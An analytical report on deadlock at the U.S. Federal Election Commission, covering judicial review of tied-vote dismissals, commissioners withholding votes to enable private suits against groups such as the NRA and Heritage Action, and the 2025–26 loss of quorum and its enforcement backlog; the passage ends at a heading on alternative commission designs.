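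Judges decide these cases under a test from *Orloski v. FEC* (1986), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears them. The court restated the test in *End Citizens United PAC v. Federal Election Commission and New Republican PAC* (2024). A dismissal is contrary to law if it resulted from an impermissible interpretation of the campaign finance law, or if the interpretation was permissible but the decision was arbitrary, capricious or an abuse of discretion. Judges seldom overturn commissioners on the evidence. The court describes its review as "extremely deferential" when the commission finds no reason to believe that anyone broke the law.

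A complainant's win in court does not impose a penalty on the respondent or guarantee an investigation. The commission has 30 days to correct its error, and if it does not, the complainant may sue the respondent directly. The gun safety group Giffords won the right to bring such a suit against affiliates of the National Rifle Association, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission Opinion*. Judge Cornelia Pillard, who dissented from part of the 2024 ruling, called judicial review "the countermeasure to otherwise predictable deadlock."

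### How half the commission came to explain the whole

A court reviewing a dismissal needs to know the reasons for it, but after a tied vote there are no reasons that a majority of commissioners shares. The D.C. Circuit worked out a solution over five years.

*Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee v. FEC* (1987) concerned a complaint that the commissioners dismissed after a tied vote. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote that judges could review such a dismissal. She conceded that a 6–0 vote "might represent a firmer exercise of prosecutorial discretion" than a tie, but declined to limit review to cases in which the commission had reached the merits. The court sent the case back so the commission or its individual members could explain themselves.

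*Common Cause v. FEC* (1988) identified four purposes for these explanations. Writing one gives commissioners a chance to notice their own mistakes, gives the court something to review, discourages the agency from treating similar people differently, and helps others predict what the agency will do. But the court added that a statement by fewer than four commissioners is not an official decision of the commission and does not have the force of law.

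Then *FEC v. National Republican Senatorial Committee* (1992) required the commissioners who had voted against proceeding, the controlling group, to state their reasons.

A later panel acknowledged that treating the reasons of the commissioners who opposed investigating as the agency's was an "apparent fiction." The D.C. Circuit confirmed in *45Committee v. FEC* (2024) that a tie does not itself dismiss a case and that a majority must vote separately to dismiss it. In most tied cases, therefore, as in the Georgia one, some of the votes to dismiss come from commissioners who wanted to investigate, but only those who opposed investigating explain the dismissal.

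In a March 2022 statement quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Citizens for Responsibility v. FEC* (2022), Weintraub said a commissioner might supply such a vote to make the record public, give the respondent an answer, expose colleagues to criticism, or help the complainant sue. None of these reasons implies that the complaint deserved to fail.

The judges had no obviously better choice than to rely on the opponents' statement, which at least comes from the people who stopped the case. If they had looked only at why the majority closed the file, they would often have learned nothing about why the complaint failed. If they had refused to accept reasons from fewer than four commissioners, a bloc could have stopped any case without having to justify its votes.

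It works badly, however, when the statement gives reasons that the other commissioners had not heard. In October 2021, Weintraub, Shana Broussard and Steven Walther wrote that one statement, in a case about a group called Freedom Vote, had "come as some surprise" to them. They said that commissioners, including one who cast a decisive vote to close the case, had understood the dispute to be about the statute of limitations. The statement that followed relied instead on practical considerations, which can prevent a lawsuit from succeeding under the D.C. Circuit's recent rulings.

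### When the reasons have to be ready

In June 2023 the D.C. Circuit set a limit on late explanations. End Citizens United, a left-leaning political committee, had complained that Donald Trump's 2020 campaign illegally asked for unlimited contributions to a super PAC, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Pushing for More FEC Accountability*. The commissioners tied and closed the file, and the controlling group published its reasons only after End Citizens United sued.

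The court refused to consider the statement. It relied on a 2020 Supreme Court decision about an immigration program, which held that an agency must defend an action with the reasons it had at the time. Otherwise its lawyers could search afterward for whatever argument a judge was most likely to accept. The court sent the complaint back to the commission for another look, according to a Law360 article reproduced in End Citizens United's *Coverage of ECU's Successful Lawsuit Against the FEC* (2023). The court did not find that the Trump campaign had broken the law.

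The commission responded by making closing votes take effect only after 30 days, and the Georgia voters are now testing whether that is enough. The controlling group in their case published its statement during the delay. The FEC argues that its decision was still open then, because commissioners could have changed course, and that a short delay for writing is reasonable anyway. Lewicki and Shklovsky answer that the commissioners committed themselves when they voted. They ask how a commissioner who disliked the statement could have taken back a vote to close, and note that the FEC has described no procedure for doing so.

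The new practice is less open to abuse than the old one because commissioners can no longer wait to see who sues. But the members who supply the votes to close a file still vote before reading the explanation. If the explanation had to come first, they could refuse to close the file when they thought the reasons given were pretextual, or when those reasons would keep a court from reviewing the case.

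### From plausible to correct

Until 2024, the controlling group also benefited from Chevron deference, a doctrine named after a 1984 Supreme Court case. Judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, even if they would have read the statute differently. The *Orloski* test included this deference. Because courts treated the controlling group's reasons as the agency's, three commissioners could win a lawsuit with a merely plausible reading, even though their three colleagues might have had an equally plausible one. The Georgia voters argue that the controlling group's reading never deserved deference, because the court had said in *Common Cause* that it was not law.

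The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, so a bloc that stops a case on a point of statutory law has to be right about it. In the Georgia case, the FEC has nonetheless asked the court to uphold the dismissal if it was "sufficiently reasonable," a phrase from a 1981 Supreme Court decision about the commission. Lewicki and Shklovsky reply that *Loper Bright* ended that standard too.

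The change does not apply to all of the blocs' disagreements. In June 2025 a federal trial judge wrote that courts may still defer to the FEC's reading of its own regulations, and many of the disputed rules, including those on coordination and on free internet material, are regulations. Judges also still defer on whether the evidence justified an investigation. If a court declines to review a case at all, the standard of review cannot help the complainant.

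### How prosecutorial discretion entered the cases

A court might decline to review a tied vote because of *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). In that case, prisoners on death row wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs that states used for lethal injections, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such a refusal, because an agency is better placed than a court to weigh its resources, chances of success and priorities. Congress can overcome the presumption by giving an agency guidelines for enforcement.

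In *Akins*, the Supreme Court contrasted campaign finance law with the usual rule in *Heckler* because Congress had expressly provided for review of FEC dismissals. But the Court also recognized that the commission keeps some prosecutorial discretion. Judges on both sides of the later argument have quoted *Akins* in support.

The D.C. Circuit first applied *Heckler* to a tie in 2018, after CREW sued over the dismissal of the complaint against the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity. The judges held, 2–1, that they could not review the dismissal because the controlling group had relied on prosecutorial discretion. Pillard, who dissented, later wrote that neither side had briefed this argument and that the FEC had disclaimed it. Although the FEC had won, Weintraub complained in a statement posted on Election Law Blog that her colleagues could now escape review with "a few newly conjured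 magic words."

The next case tested how few words would be enough. CREW had accused New Models, a nonprofit, of failing to register as a political committee. In 2012 New Models gave nearly $3.1 million to super PACs, 68.5% of its spending that year. The general counsel recommended finding reason to believe a violation had occurred. With one seat empty and one member recused, the other four commissioners split two to two, then all voted to dismiss.

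The two commissioners who had opposed an investigation published a 31-page legal analysis concluding that New Models was not a political committee. On the last page they also invoked prosecutorial discretion, because the conduct was old and the group no longer seemed active. In 2021 a D.C. Circuit panel held, again by two to one, that invoking discretion put the whole dismissal beyond review. A court may review a dismissal only if the decision "rests solely on legal interpretation."

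Judge Patricia Millett objected in dissent that commissioners could now protect a legal ruling by "tacking a cursory reference to prosecutorial discretion" onto the end. CREW (2021) quoted this line when it asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. The court refused in December 2022. Judge Neomi Rao defended the refusal in an opinion that three colleagues joined, and Millett and Pillard dissented.

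### Rao and Millett on New Models

Rao argued from the separation of powers that deciding whom to prosecute is an executive task. The general statute on judicial review also excludes decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion. In Rao's view, the campaign finance law did not change this. It allows a court to declare a dismissal "contrary to law," but a dismissal that rests on a separate, discretionary ground does not meet that standard, even if the commissioners also made a legal mistake. A ruling on the mistake would be only advice, because the discretionary ground would still support the dismissal. Rao cited a 1987 Supreme Court decision that forbids judges to review a legal question within an otherwise unreviewable decision, even if they could review that question on its own.

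Rao also rejected the complaint that the ruling gave power to a minority, reasoning that Congress had done that with the four-vote rule. She thought the fear of "magic words" was overstated, and listed several dismissals since the 2021 ruling in which the controlling commissioners had not mentioned discretion.

Millett agreed that ties were a natural result of the four-vote rule, but thought Congress had provided judicial review for that very reason. She stressed that nearly everything the two commissioners wrote was about the law, and that they had described their legal analysis as sufficient by itself to decide the case. Other groups would now rely on that analysis in planning their spending, yet no court could correct it. She called the rule barring review "a judicial-review kill switch" and thought it let a minority of an agency become "a law unto itself."

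Millett answered the concern about executive power by saying that a court's declaration never forces the commission to prosecute. If the commission declines, the complainant carries on the case at its own expense. She was also troubled that the commissioners had judged New Models by its spending over its whole lifetime, because a trial judge had rejected that approach the year before and the commission had not appealed. Rao disputed this, saying the commissioners had cited the earlier decision and applied its reasoning.

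Rao has the stronger argument on the narrow question of mixed reasons. Courts often uphold a decision that has one good ground and one bad one. Millett argues that the legal analysis was sufficient by itself, but that does not show that the discretionary ground was insufficient. Rao's argument holds only if two commissioners can exercise the discretion of a six-member agency, however. Her list of exceptions also offers limited reassurance, because blocs have cited discretion so often since 2018.

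### The case of Rick Scott

A second suit by End Citizens United directly raised the question of whose discretion it is. In May 2017 Rick Scott, then the Republican governor of Florida, became chairman of New Republican, a super PAC. He left the post that December and announced a Senate campaign the following April. The Campaign Legal Center's *Opposing Special Interest Loopholes in Campaign Finance Law Enforcement*, which presents the complainant's side, reports that New Republican raised more than $2 million by the end of March 2018. The group spent over $29 million on that year's election, almost all of it to help Scott or oppose the Democratic incumbent, Bill Nelson.

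End Citizens United filed two complaints. In April 2018, it alleged that Scott had been a candidate since May 2017, so he should have registered then and the super PAC New Republican should have obeyed the fundraising limits for groups that a candidate controls. In September, it alleged that New Republican had also coordinated two television advertisements with Scott.

The general counsel recommended finding reason to believe some of the April allegations. The staff found little evidence of coordination except timing, and the super PAC's new head, Blaise Hazelwood, had sworn that she placed the advertisements without consulting Scott or his campaign. The staff suggested waiting to see what an investigation of the other allegations turned up.

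On May 20, 2021, the commissioners split three to three on finding reason to believe, according to the FEC. A few weeks later, a motion to dismiss the late-registration claims "under Heckler v. Chaney" also failed three to three, as did two motions to clear or dismiss the respondents on the fundraising claims. The commissioners then voted five to one to close the file. In July the three Republicans, Dickerson, Cooksey and Trainor, explained that they had used their prosecutorial discretion because an investigation would be expensive and the agency had a large backlog.

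The commission did not defend itself in court, so the super PAC New Republican defended the case instead, and a trial judge ruled in the super PAC's favor in 2022. A D.C. Circuit panel agreed on January 19, 2024, in an opinion by Judge Rao. Judge Pillard dissented on the April complaint.

| Allegation | The three commissioners' reason | Rao's majority | Pillard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott and his campaign registered late | Prosecutorial discretion | Not reviewable | Reviewable |
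| New Republican broke fundraising rules under Scott's control | No reason to believe | Not reviewable | Reviewable |
| Scott broke the same rules | Lack of evidence | Not reviewable | Reviewable |
| New Republican coordinated advertisements with Scott | Lack of evidence | Reviewable, but lawful | Agreed with the majority |

The middle rows show how broadly courts had come to apply the rule. In their conclusion, the three commissioners invoked discretion only for the late registration. Rao pointed to another sentence, where they invoked it for "this Matter," and reasoned that the fundraising claims depended on whether Scott had been a candidate. Pillard thought the commissioners had said plainly which claims they meant.

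Pillard argued more broadly that *Heckler* protects an agency's decisions, and here the agency had not decided to use its discretion, because a motion to do so had failed. She thought it perverse that a statement courts had demanded so that they could review ties should become a bloc's "ticket to bypass judicial review altogether." She left open whether four commissioners could end a case at this stage by voting to dismiss it as a matter of discretion.

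Rao replied that the campaign finance law does not require four votes to dismiss a complaint, and that no precedent requires judges to ignore discretion when it was the reason for a tie. Pillard countered that the law requires a majority vote for all the commission's decisions.

Pillard's position fits *Common Cause* better. A statement of reasons can be good evidence of why a case stalled without being an act of the commission, and the failed motion makes it hard to say that the commission had chosen to save its resources. But under her rule, three commissioners who sincerely think a case is not worth the money would need a colleague from the other side to agree before a court had to respect their judgment. The other side might refuse just to get the case into court.

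On October 15, 2024, the full court threw out the panel's judgment and agreed to rehear the case. *D.C. Circuit Grants En Banc Review to Consider Reviewability of FEC Enforcement*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, took this as a sign that most of the judges wanted to make review easier. Two judges who had sat out the 2022 vote took part this time. The court also asked for arguments on whether to keep the *Orloski* test, because Rao had questioned whether a dismissal that is merely arbitrary should count as contrary to law. The FEC, which had by then appeared in the case, did not propose abandoning the test.

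The judges heard nearly three hours of argument on February 25, 2025. Sullivan (2025) reported for Law360, a legal news service, that several judges were skeptical of the rulings that had shielded the commission, while others asked whether End Citizens United had the right to sue. If the court decides the group had no right to sue, the case could end without settling whether three commissioners can invoke discretion for the agency.

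The court had still not issued an opinion more than sixteen months after the argument, as the magazine Reason noted in *What Happened to End Citizens United PAC v. FEC?*, and it appears to have issued none by early December 2026. Vacating the panel's judgment in the Scott case left in place the 2018 and 2021 rulings on which it relied. Trial judges must follow those rulings, and *Orloski*, until the full court or the Supreme Court overrules them.

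## How have commissioners used withheld votes to get round a tie?

Three commissioners can stop an investigation, but they need votes from the other side to close the file, and again to defend the agency if the complainant sues. Commissioners long supplied these votes as a formality. Around 2020, the Democrats and the independent Steven Walther began to withhold them in some cases, hoping that a court would let the complainant sue the accused group directly.

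### How a tie became a lawsuit

The method depended on secrecy. Pending cases are confidential, so a complainant normally learns of a tied vote only when the agency closes the file. A court that did not know of the vote could find that the agency had unlawfully failed to act. If the agency still seemed to do nothing, the complainant could then bring a private suit.

The case of Heritage Action for America, a conservative advocacy group, shows how commissioners have withheld votes to get round a tie. The dates come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Heritage Action for America v. Federal Election Commission* (2023).

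1. In October 2018 the Campaign Legal Center complained that Heritage Action had not named the donors who paid for some of its election spending. In February 2021, having heard nothing, it sued the FEC.
2. In April 2021 the two Democrats and Walther voted to find reason to believe, and the three Republicans voted against. The commissioners then split three to three on closing the file, so the first tie stayed secret.
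3. The FEC did not appear in court, since defending a suit also takes four votes.
4. On March 25, 2022, a judge who knew nothing of the votes entered a default judgment, which is a ruling against a party that does not defend itself. He gave the commission 30 days to act.
5. On April 7 the commissioners failed twice more to find reason to believe and twice more to close the file. They told neither the judge nor the two sides.
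6. On May 3 the judge allowed a private suit, and the Campaign Legal Center sued Heritage Action two days later.

Much the same happened to 45Committee, a group that the Campaign Legal Center accused of spending money on the 2016 presidential election without registering as a political committee. On one day in June 2020, the commissioners tied on whether to investigate and on whether to defend the FEC in court, and failed several times to dismiss the complaint. In November 2021 a court that did not know about these votes ruled that the agency had not acted at all.

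The commissioners also did not defend some dismissals in court. For example, the FEC did not appear when End Citizens United challenged the dismissal of its complaint about Trump's 2020 campaign.

### Why the commissioners withheld their votes

Ellen Weintraub said she was using "the small amount of leverage" she had. She thought her view of a case had a better chance in court, though she did not assume that judges would always agree with her.

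It had little chance if she voted to close the file, because the controlling group could then prevent review by citing prosecutorial discretion.

McPhail (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington*, defended Weintraub, Shana Broussard and Walther on this ground. A commissioner who believed that somebody had broken the law was being asked to end the case without knowing the official reason, and perhaps also to end the complainant's chance of a hearing. The Heritage Action case supports this argument, because the Republicans did not publish their reasons until 13 months after the first tie, eight days after the private suit began. They described their votes as an exercise of prosecutorial discretion. In the 45Committee case, the explanation took 26 months.

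McPhail also argued that a tie need not be final. The commissioners tied on every question in a case about the American Conservative Union in December 2016, then reconsidered and approved a settlement the following October. That is a good reason to keep some files open for a while. The argument is weaker in the Heritage Action case, because neither bloc had changed its position in a year and Weintraub's remarks suggest she wanted the dispute to go to court rather than end in a compromise.

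McPhail inferred from the four-vote rule that Congress intended the agency to lose lawsuits by default when its commissioners could not agree to defend it. The statute allows that reading, though commissioners had rarely acted on it before.

The Democrats were using the same kind of power the Republicans had used against them. The rules that let three commissioners block an investigation also let three stop the agency from closing a file or defending itself. As long as the Democrats chose not to use those two vetoes, a tie did the Republicans little harm.

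### What the respondents did not know

In May 2022 Allen Dickerson, Sean Cooksey and Trey Trainor counted eight cases in which their colleagues had refused to close the file more than a year after the final votes on the merits. They called closing a file "a nominal housekeeping act" and said their colleagues were giving the public the impression that the commission had not started work it had already finished. Trainor complained that judges were "getting a one-sided story." *Appellants' Brief* (Spies, Avers and Ziegler, 2026) quoted his remark on behalf of the National Rifle Association (NRA).

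Yeates (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Institute for Free Speech and Former FEC Commissioner*, pointed out that the enforcement provisions do not mention a vote to close the file. The commission added that vote to protect confidentiality. It told respondents in its guidebook that if it did not find probable cause, "the case is closed and the parties are notified." A respondent who read this would expect to hear about a failed vote.

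The secrecy hurt the respondents' defense. Heritage Action could not tell the judge that the commission had already voted on the complaint, because it did not know. 45Committee filed a freedom-of-information request and received a voting record with everything blacked out except the vote on defending the lawsuit. 45Committee asked the judge to infer that the commissioners had voted on the complaint too, but the judge declined to speculate and allowed the private suit.

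McPhail replied that the secrecy exists for the respondents' benefit and that they can waive it, which both groups did only after the default judgments. This is a weak answer, because the commissioners voted again within weeks of each waiver (45Committee's in November 2021 and Heritage Action's on March 31, 2022), and the commission still did not tell the respondent.

But a private suit does not punish anyone by itself, since the complainant still has to prove in court that the respondent broke the law. The claim that a tie had always ended a case is also doubtful. In April 2021 Dickerson and others unsuccessfully proposed a rule requiring the commission to dismiss a complaint after a tie. They would hardly have needed one if the existing rules had already required dismissal.

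### Does a failed vote count as acting?

Heritage Action sued the FEC for hiding the votes, and Judge Carl Nichols ruled for Heritage Action in July 2023. He reasoned that the commission cannot gather evidence without four votes, so any later vote would rest on the same material as the first. He concluded that a tie on whether there was reason to believe a violation had occurred amounted to a dismissal, which the commission had to disclose promptly. Nichols also threw out the private suit, because the votes of April 7, 2022, showed that the commission had acted within the 30 days.

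The D.C. Circuit reached a similar result by different reasoning in *Campaign Legal Center v. 45Committee, Inc.* (2024). The commissioners had voted on the complaint again in December 2021, within the 30 days the court had given them. Three voted to find reason to believe, two voted against and one abstained, so the motion failed. A motion to dismiss failed the same day. The public learned of these votes only when the commission closed the file in August 2022, four months after the Campaign Legal Center had sued 45Committee.

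The question was whether a vote that decided nothing could satisfy an order to act. The Campaign Legal Center said the commission acts only by majority, so it had to open an investigation or dismiss the complaint. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan disagreed. The statute gives respondents a chance to reply before the commission "conducts any vote on the complaint," apart from a vote to dismiss. Under this wording, holding the vote is a step in its own right. The law also separates suits over inaction from suits over dismissals. If a failed vote counted as inaction, both kinds of suit would raise the same grievance, that the commission had not found reason to believe.

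A complainant who sues because the agency has done nothing can therefore force it to vote, but not to reach a particular result. Srinivasan wrote that, for this purpose, a vote that fails 3–3 or 0–6 is equivalent to one that succeeds. The decision ended the private suit against 45Committee.

The appeals court took the view that a tie does not itself dismiss a complaint. This undercut the reasoning behind Nichols's ruling on disclosure, though the court said it was not deciding whether the secrecy was lawful. In January 2025 the court also upheld the end of the private suit against Heritage Action, because the commission had complied by voting.

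### Giffords and the National Rifle Association

Nearly all the private suits filed since 2019 have failed, according to Spies and colleagues. The main exception began in a case that the FEC defended at least in part.

In 2018 the gun safety group Giffords and the Campaign Legal Center filed four complaints about the NRA. According to the FEC, they alleged that the NRA had used shell corporations and shared vendors to coordinate spending with at least seven federal candidates. On April 24, 2019, Giffords sued over the agency's inaction. Two weeks later, a motion to defend the suit got only three of the four votes it needed. The commissioners then unanimously authorized a defense on terms that the FEC has blacked out.

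For 16 months of 2019 and 2020 the commission had no quorum and could not vote on the complaints. Wilkins (2026), in *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission*, described the votes it held once it had a quorum again. On February 23, 2021, with one commissioner recused, three voted to find reason to believe in all four cases and two voted against, so the motion failed. A motion to close the file then failed by two votes to three.

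This time the FEC's lawyers told the judge, Emmet Sullivan, about the votes. On September 30, 2021, he ruled that the agency's pace had been largely justified until February 23, but that doing nothing for the next seven months was unreasonable. He gave it 30 days to decide whether there was reason to believe the law had been broken. The commissioners discussed the cases again in October but still could not agree. On November 1 Sullivan allowed a private suit, and Giffords sued the next day. It is seeking a penalty of $35 million, according to the NRA's lawyers.

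The commission closed the files in 2022 and published the reasons of the two commissioners who had voted no, Dickerson and Trainor. They thought the charges were speculative and that sworn statements had refuted them. They did not rely on prosecutorial discretion, so Giffords could have asked a court to review the dismissal, but it continued its private suit instead.

In January 2024 the NRA asked Sullivan to set aside the judgment that had allowed the suit. It argued that the case against the FEC had ended with the votes of February 2021, and that the agency's lawyers had suspiciously failed to say so. Sullivan refused, and the NRA appealed, citing the *45Committee* ruling. Its lawyers also quoted Weintraub, who had said that she "quite consciously and intentionally" cast the votes that led to the private suit and made "zero apologies" for it.

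*Brief for Appellee the Federal Election Commission* (Stevenson, Contino and colleagues, 2026) denied any collusion and said the agency had kept the court informed. Weintraub's remark shows that she wanted a private suit, but it does not show that the FEC's lawyers worked with Giffords to get one. McPhail added that the *45Committee* ruling covers an agency that a court believes has done nothing at all. Sullivan knew about the failed votes and objected to the lack of progress after them, so another failed vote would not have met his objection.

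That distinction seems sound, but the D.C. Circuit did not rule on it. On September 4, 2026, the court dismissed the appeal because only a party to a case may appeal, and the NRA had joined the case solely to unseal records. The NRA had then waited more than two years to challenge the judgment. The dismissal left Giffords free to continue its private suit, which was still pending in February 2026, more than seven years after the complaints.

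### What the commission changed

The first change came in August 2022, when Dara Lindenbaum joined the commission and gave the Republicans a fourth vote for closing stalled cases. The commission closed the 45Committee file that month, and on September 7 it told the NRA that it had closed the files in the NRA cases too.

In August 2023, a month after Nichols's ruling, the commission began requiring its lawyers to give the court sealed copies of its vote records in these suits. Previously, McPhail explained, the lawyers could report on a case under seal only if the commissioners had authorized a defense on the merits. Each bloc can still refuse to defend the agency, but a judge should no longer conclude that the commission has done nothing when it has voted. Under a policy issued in January 2025, the FEC also notifies respondents within 48 hours when a court sends a case back to it.

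These changes removed much of the secrecy around withheld votes, and the *45Committee* ruling removed much of the incentive to withhold them. If a court finds that the commission has failed to act, the commission can now prevent a private suit by holding one vote within 30 days, even if that vote fails. But a bloc can still keep a tied case open, which leaves the complainant with no dismissal to challenge. The complainant can then only argue, as Giffords did, that the commission voted once and then let the case sit.

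## What happens when too few commissioners remain to vote?

With fewer than four commissioners in office, the FEC has no quorum and cannot use its main powers. The remaining commissioners cannot fix this by changing their minds, as they can with a deadlock.

The commission has lost its quorum four times since 2008. The latest loss began at the end of April 2025 and had lasted 19 months by early December 2026.

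### How a lost quorum differs from a tie

Unlike a tie, the loss of a quorum stops even the cases that nobody disputes. For example, commissioners rarely disagree about fines for late reports, but they cannot impose any without a quorum.

Without a quorum, commissioners cannot vote to close a file, though they can after a tie. The case therefore stays confidential, and the respondent remains accused. With the file still open, the complainant has no dismissal to challenge and can sue only over the delay. A judge may excuse that delay, as Judge Sullivan largely did for the months without a quorum in the National Rifle Association case.

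A lost quorum could in theory make private suits easier to bring. A commission of two or three members cannot hold the vote that has been enough to prevent such a suit since the *45Committee* ruling. It also cannot authorize a defense if a complainant files a new suit over the delay. But a judge might well decide that an agency with no power to act has not broken the law by failing to act.

The commissioners are responsible for a tie, but the commission loses its quorum when too many members leave and the president does not nominate successors or the Senate does not confirm them.

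### Four losses since 2008

| Period | Length | What took the commission below four | What restored the quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to mid-2008 | About six months | Three temporary appointments expired during a fight over nominees | The Senate confirmed five members |
| September 2019 to June 2020 | About nine months | Matthew Petersen resigned | The Senate confirmed Trey Trainor |
| July to December 2020 | About five months | Caroline Hunter resigned | The Senate confirmed three members |
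| From the end of April 2025 | 19 months by early December 2026 | Allen Dickerson left, after another resignation and a firing | Two nominees were awaiting a Senate vote |

The 2008 loss of a quorum came during the presidential primaries. Senator John McCain, soon to be the Republican nominee, wanted to leave the public funding program, which would have limited his spending. The commission's chairman told him that withdrawing required four votes, but only two commissioners were in office. McCain's campaign went ahead as if he had withdrawn.

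In each of the three later losses of a quorum, the commission was already down to four members when one more left. It had been working with four since 2018 when a resignation ended its quorum in 2019, so the president and the Senate had had plenty of time to fill the other seats.

### How the commission shrank to two

At the start of 2025 all six seats were filled. Sean Cooksey, a Republican, resigned in January. On February 6 Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic chair, published a letter from President Trump removing her from the commission, effective immediately.

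Weintraub's term had expired in 2007, and she had stayed because nobody had replaced her. Trump could have ended her service at any time by nominating a successor and getting the Senate to confirm them. He fired her instead, which left the seat empty. Weintraub said this was not a legal way to replace a commissioner, but she did not get the seat back.

The commission had four members until Dickerson, a Republican, left at the end of April. Greenwood (2026) reports in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that Trainor, the last Republican, resigned five months later to run for Congress in Texas, a race he lost. His resignation left two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum.

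If Weintraub had stayed, the commission would have kept its quorum until Trainor left in October, so her firing can account for about the first five months of the gap. After that, the commission would have had only three members even with her, and the gap continued because nobody filled the vacancies.

Trump did not nominate anyone until February 2026, more than nine months after the commission lost its quorum. He chose two Republican lawyers, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson. Although his party controlled the Senate, the Rules Committee did not question the nominees until mid-November, about nine months later, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *Senate Panel Holds Long-Awaited Hearing for Trump's FEC Picks*.

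By then Republicans had reason to hurry, because Democrats had won nine Senate seats in the midterm elections and would control the chamber from January. Ten former Republican commissioners had also urged a quick vote. On December 3 the Senate voted 51 to 36 to limit debate on a resolution to consider a batch of nominations together. All the votes in favor came from Republicans, according to Yeas & Nays' *An executive resolution authorizing the en bloc consideration in Executive Session* (2026).

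The batch apparently included Stow and Woodson. On the morning of December 7, Greenwood expected the Senate to vote that evening on more than 100 nominees, including these two, and thought it would probably confirm them. They might not have taken office immediately after that vote. In July, the Senate adopted a similar resolution on a Thursday but was on track to approve the nominees the following week at the earliest, according to *Energy, environment nominees move closer to confirmation* (Quiñones, 2026).

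### Whether a president may fire a commissioner

Campaign finance law sets a commissioner's term at six years but does not specify when a president may remove one. By contrast, the law on the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business competition and consumer protection, allows removal for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Supreme Court considered the constitutionality of that kind of protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which it decided on June 29, 2026. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic trade commissioner, without claiming any of those grounds. An FEC commissioner would have a weaker case than Slaughter, because she would first have to show that Congress had limited removal without writing it down. The appeals court that removed the congressional officers from the FEC in 1993 thought the agency's structure and its members' fixed terms probably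 implied such a limit. But an implied limit can hardly be stronger than an express one, so *Slaughter* could weaken the FEC commissioners' argument, though it could not add an express limit to their statute.

### What the staff could still do

Much of the agency's daily work needs no vote from the commissioners. Its staff kept processing and publishing campaigns' financial reports, and they flagged missing data and contributions that seemed to exceed the limits, as Greenwood notes. Voters could still look up who had given money to a candidate.

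The early stages of enforcement don't require a vote either, so staff could still process a complaint up to the point of writing a report that recommends what to do. The agency's lawyers also filed briefs in 2026 in the Georgia and National Rifle Association cases, which had begun while the commission had a quorum.

The staff could not act on violations they found. Michael Beckel of Issue One, in *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, compared the agency to a referee who "couldn't call a single foul" during most of the 2026 midterm campaign. The comparison is fair for penalties but leaves out the value of publishing the reports.

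The agency also lost experienced people. Its financial report for fiscal year 2026, which Greenwood quotes, estimated that it had lost about 229 years of institutional knowledge when they left. The report warned that the agency was finding it harder to pass on what employees knew and to keep enough backup staff in important areas. New commissioners would depend on the remaining staff to prepare the cases that had piled up.

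### The backlog and the five-year limit

The backlog grew because complaints kept arriving and nobody could close a case. Pending cases rose from 154 to 307 in a year, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law*. The increase of 153 should be close to the number of new cases that year.

Restoring the quorum would not quickly clear the backlog if the FEC worked at its 2024 pace. It closed 162 matters under review that year, when it had a full commission. If complaints kept coming in at the recent rate, that pace would reduce the backlog by fewer than ten cases a year. The FEC has worked faster, closing 248 in 2021 after the previous loss of a quorum, but it had six members then, and the two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same kinds of case.

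Greenwood reports that roughly a third of the waiting cases, or about 100, are close to the five-year limit on seeking civil penalties. The 19 months without a quorum used up nearly a third of the five years. Even if the commissioners agreed on all of these cases, they would still have to take each one through its remaining stages before the deadline. A respondent can agree to extend the deadline but has little reason to do so.

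Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) excerpts a New York Times report that dozens of complaints would probably end in dismissal. Respondents in the pending cases include the president, a former White House press secretary and the richest man in the world. The complaints against them may be weak, and some would surely have tied or failed before six commissioners. But if the deadline passes before the commission can vote, respondents will be protected whether or not they broke the law.

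People who wanted advice on following the law also could not get an advisory opinion at any point in the 2026 general election campaign. The midterms were on course to be the most expensive on record. In July 2026, two members of Congress made a request to the agency about the use of AI in campaigns, according to CBS News. The two remaining commissioners had no power to add to the 2024 interpretive rule on AI.

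### Four members, four vetoes

If the Senate confirms Stow and Woodson, the commission will have two Democrats and two Republicans. It will be able to meet and vote again, but any action that needs four votes will have to be unanimous.

With only four commissioners, one member of either party can block an investigation. An absence or recusal has the same effect as a vote against, so a case in which one commissioner has a conflict of interest cannot proceed until somebody fills another seat. If each commissioner decided independently and had an even chance of favoring enforcement, a motion would pass about 6% of the time with four members, compared with 34% with six.

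That model is too pessimistic about ordinary cases, because the commissioners often agree. The four-member commission of 2018 and 2019 still decided about two-thirds of the matters before it, though it tied on the Correct the Record complaint.

Moderates would also lose much of their influence. Lindenbaum's vote had been enough to give the Republicans a majority since 2022, but it would no longer be enough unless Broussard agreed too. A Republican willing to investigate would likewise need the other Republican's vote. The majority behind the 2024 canvassing opinion could not form again until the commission had at least five members.

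Refusing to close a file would become easier. Before 2022 that took a bloc of three, but now one commissioner could keep a tied case open, or stop the agency from defending itself when the complainant sued. Any member could use this power to bargain. In the oldest cases, a commissioner who wants no penalty would have more leverage, since they only have to wait for the five-year limit.

The commission would also be back at four members, the size from which it lost its quorum in 2019, 2020 and 2025. One resignation or firing would end the quorum again. With a fifth and a sixth member, the commission could lose two members and still have a quorum, but at most one of the new members could be a Republican, and from January 2027 a Democratic Senate would have to confirm them both.

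## Would a different design work better?

New members would let the commission vote again, but it could still tie. Since at least 2003, members of Congress have proposed changing the number of seats, the powers of the chair, or the rule that a case stops when the commissioners disagree. Some states and other federal agencies already use versions of these designs.

### Five seats instead of six

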